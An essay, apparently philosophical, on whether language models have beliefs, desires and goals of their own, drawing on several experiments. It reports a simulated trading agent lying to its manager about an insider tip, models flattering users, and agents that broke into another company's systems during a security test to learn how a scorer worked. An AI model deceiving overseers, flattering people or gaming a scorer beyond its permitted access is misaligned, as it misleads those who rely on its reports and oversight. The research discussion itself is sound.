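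The patterns were fairly consistent, since GPT-5 and o3 built things in all six of their runs and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its own. Szeider attributes this mainly to training. But he ran each model only three times, and with very little randomness in its output, which makes repeated runs more alike. None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session. This fits the view that a system can pursue goals without wanting to preserve itself, although the agents had little opportunity to do either in ten cycles with only a memory and a message tool.

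### One agent or many?

A slight change of wording can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a desire is whatever best explains a system's behaviour, the behaviour has to be consistent enough for a desire to explain it. It would be hard to say that someone wanted a new library if they campaigned for it on Monday and against it on Tuesday. The problem also arises if a desire is an internal state, because such a state has to guide behaviour reliably.

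The first of two possible answers is that every conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, a model that plays chess with one user and writes poetry for another hasn't changed its mind, because the chess player and the poet are different agents with different motives. Each agent is consistent enough during its conversation that we can use its motives to predict what it does. For example, we can predict the chess player's moves by assuming that it wants to win.

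This answer gives each conversation a goal, but usually one the user supplied. It also makes it harder to explain what stays the same across conversations. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions independently, so on this view each reply came from a different agent, yet the replies fit together. We could say that the agents resemble one another because they share weights, as identical twins share genes. But then at least some of the preferences belong to what the agents share, and it is less obvious why we should count the agents separately.

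An experiment by Szeider shows how much the conversation affects what a model says about itself. After the ten cycles, he asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (something like a human being's). He then gave each model the records of other models' runs as if they were its own. Grok gave itself an average of 1 when it read the records of its own runs, but 9.3 when it read Claude Sonnet's. These ratings are about experience, not wanting, and are little evidence of whether either model has experience. But if the text of a conversation can change a model's description of itself that much, it could presumably change its description of what it wants.

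Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, produces the different answers. A model that praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a rival may be trying to please both. Its inconsistent statements would then be evidence that it sometimes lies, not that it has no beliefs.

If language models aim to please the user, that would explain quite a lot. A model can infer what the user wants from a plea for effort, or from a remark that there is no point in trying. It can infer much less from the number of lives that an imaginary sponsor will save. But models also refuse requests, which rarely pleases the person who made them. A defender of the theory could say that the model is then pleasing its developer, or an ideal user who wouldn't make such a request. But if defenders can keep choosing different people for the model to please, including imaginary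 ones, the theory would fit anything a model did.

The theory is more useful if it makes risky predictions. A model that wants to please should change a correct answer when the user seems disappointed, and do so less often if it learns that the user values being corrected. It should also do little when no user is present. The agents that studied ants and their own memories don't quite fit this last prediction, unless we suppose they were trying to please the operator or whoever wrote the prompt.

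Agents that use tools give clearer evidence of goals within a single task. A coding agent can divide a job into steps, write the program, run tests and try another method if a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to describe such an agent as wanting to give the user a working program. But they point out that the user sets the goal and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They add that the agents' dispositions come from training, prompts and instructions, with no clear order of priority among them. They cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training gives models shallow habits of response rather than the ability to weigh conflicting norms.

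A goal from outside doesn't rule out a motive, and lack of memory needn't either, since a man who can't form new memories may still be thirsty all afternoon. The mixture of dispositions is a more serious problem. People also have conflicting motives, as Neisser emphasised, but a person's motives compete over years and she can notice the conflict. If a new prompt can replace one of the agent's apparent priorities with another, the agent held the first less firmly than we might have thought.

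### Where did the objective come from?

Suppose an agent hides something from its manager, and this helps it make money. It may have a goal of its own, or it may be playing a part that somebody wrote for it. Shkolnikov compares the second case to a person reading from a misleading script. The listener is deceived either way, but the plan to deceive came from whoever wrote the script.

Shkolnikov looked for the source of such a plan in a simulated trading company. An agent called Alpha trades on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, whose weights are public, so he could measure how strongly each model favoured "No" before it answered. This measurement matters because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can give a false answer even though it favoured the true one.

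The models' answers depended on what the manager knew. Gemma's tendency to hide the tip was 33 percentage points higher when she didn't know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So the false answer wasn't just a factual mistake, although the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question and almost disappeared for Qwen under one wording.

He then varied how much the prompt supplied. One version gave the model only the role of Alpha. Another added the objective of keeping the profits and said that a truthful report would forfeit them. The last version also told Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this plan increased Gemma's tendency to hide the tip by a further 48 points and Qwen's by 24. The last two versions should have produced similar results if the objective had been enough for the models to work out the plan.

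Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them more likely to hide the tip, even when hiding it would lose money. This suggests that they weren't simply pursuing Alpha's stated goal either. Perhaps they associated the phrase with a certain kind of trader and wrote what such a trader would say. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably keep track of which answer would pay.

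None of this rules out that a model can form a plan to deceive. Even when the prompt gives no objective, the model may have learned one in training, from stories about dishonest traders or from rewards for success. Shkolnikov argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model has an objective of its own, because its training and input, with some randomness in the choice of words, are enough to explain its response.

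This is persuasive as an argument about evidence, but it doesn't rule out that an objective from training is the model's own. The would-be surgeon's ambition is hers even though her mother talked her into it. Shkolnikov himself accepts that a Venus flytrap has biological objectives, which it didn't choose.

Researchers can often find out which source an objective depends on. Suppose a travel agent program is prompted to save money and always books the cheapest flight. If it starts booking comfortable flights when researchers delete that instruction, the objective came from the prompt. If it still books cheap ones, the objective may have come from training. Alternatively, the program may be inferring that most travellers like to save money, in which case telling it that this traveller is rich and has a bad back should change the booking. An objective that persisted through all these changes,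 and that the program found new ways to pursue, would be a much better candidate for a motive than one that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular sentence.

The software around the model needs the same treatment. A program may restart the model, return the results of its actions and keep the task open until the work passes a test. If an agent keeps trying for six hours, this program may be the reason. Shkolnikov adds that persistence without such a program is also weak evidence of a motive, because a language model keeps producing text until it produces a stop signal.

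METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during a security test seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had assigned them that goal. "Motivated" could mean that this goal best explains what the agents did, which requires no claim about what went on inside them. It could also mean that they were trying to score well and needed to understand the scorer to do it, which would make the goal instrumental. Or they could have wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake. One way to tell would be to give such agents full marks in advance, in a properly isolated test, and see whether they still tried to find out how the scorer worked.
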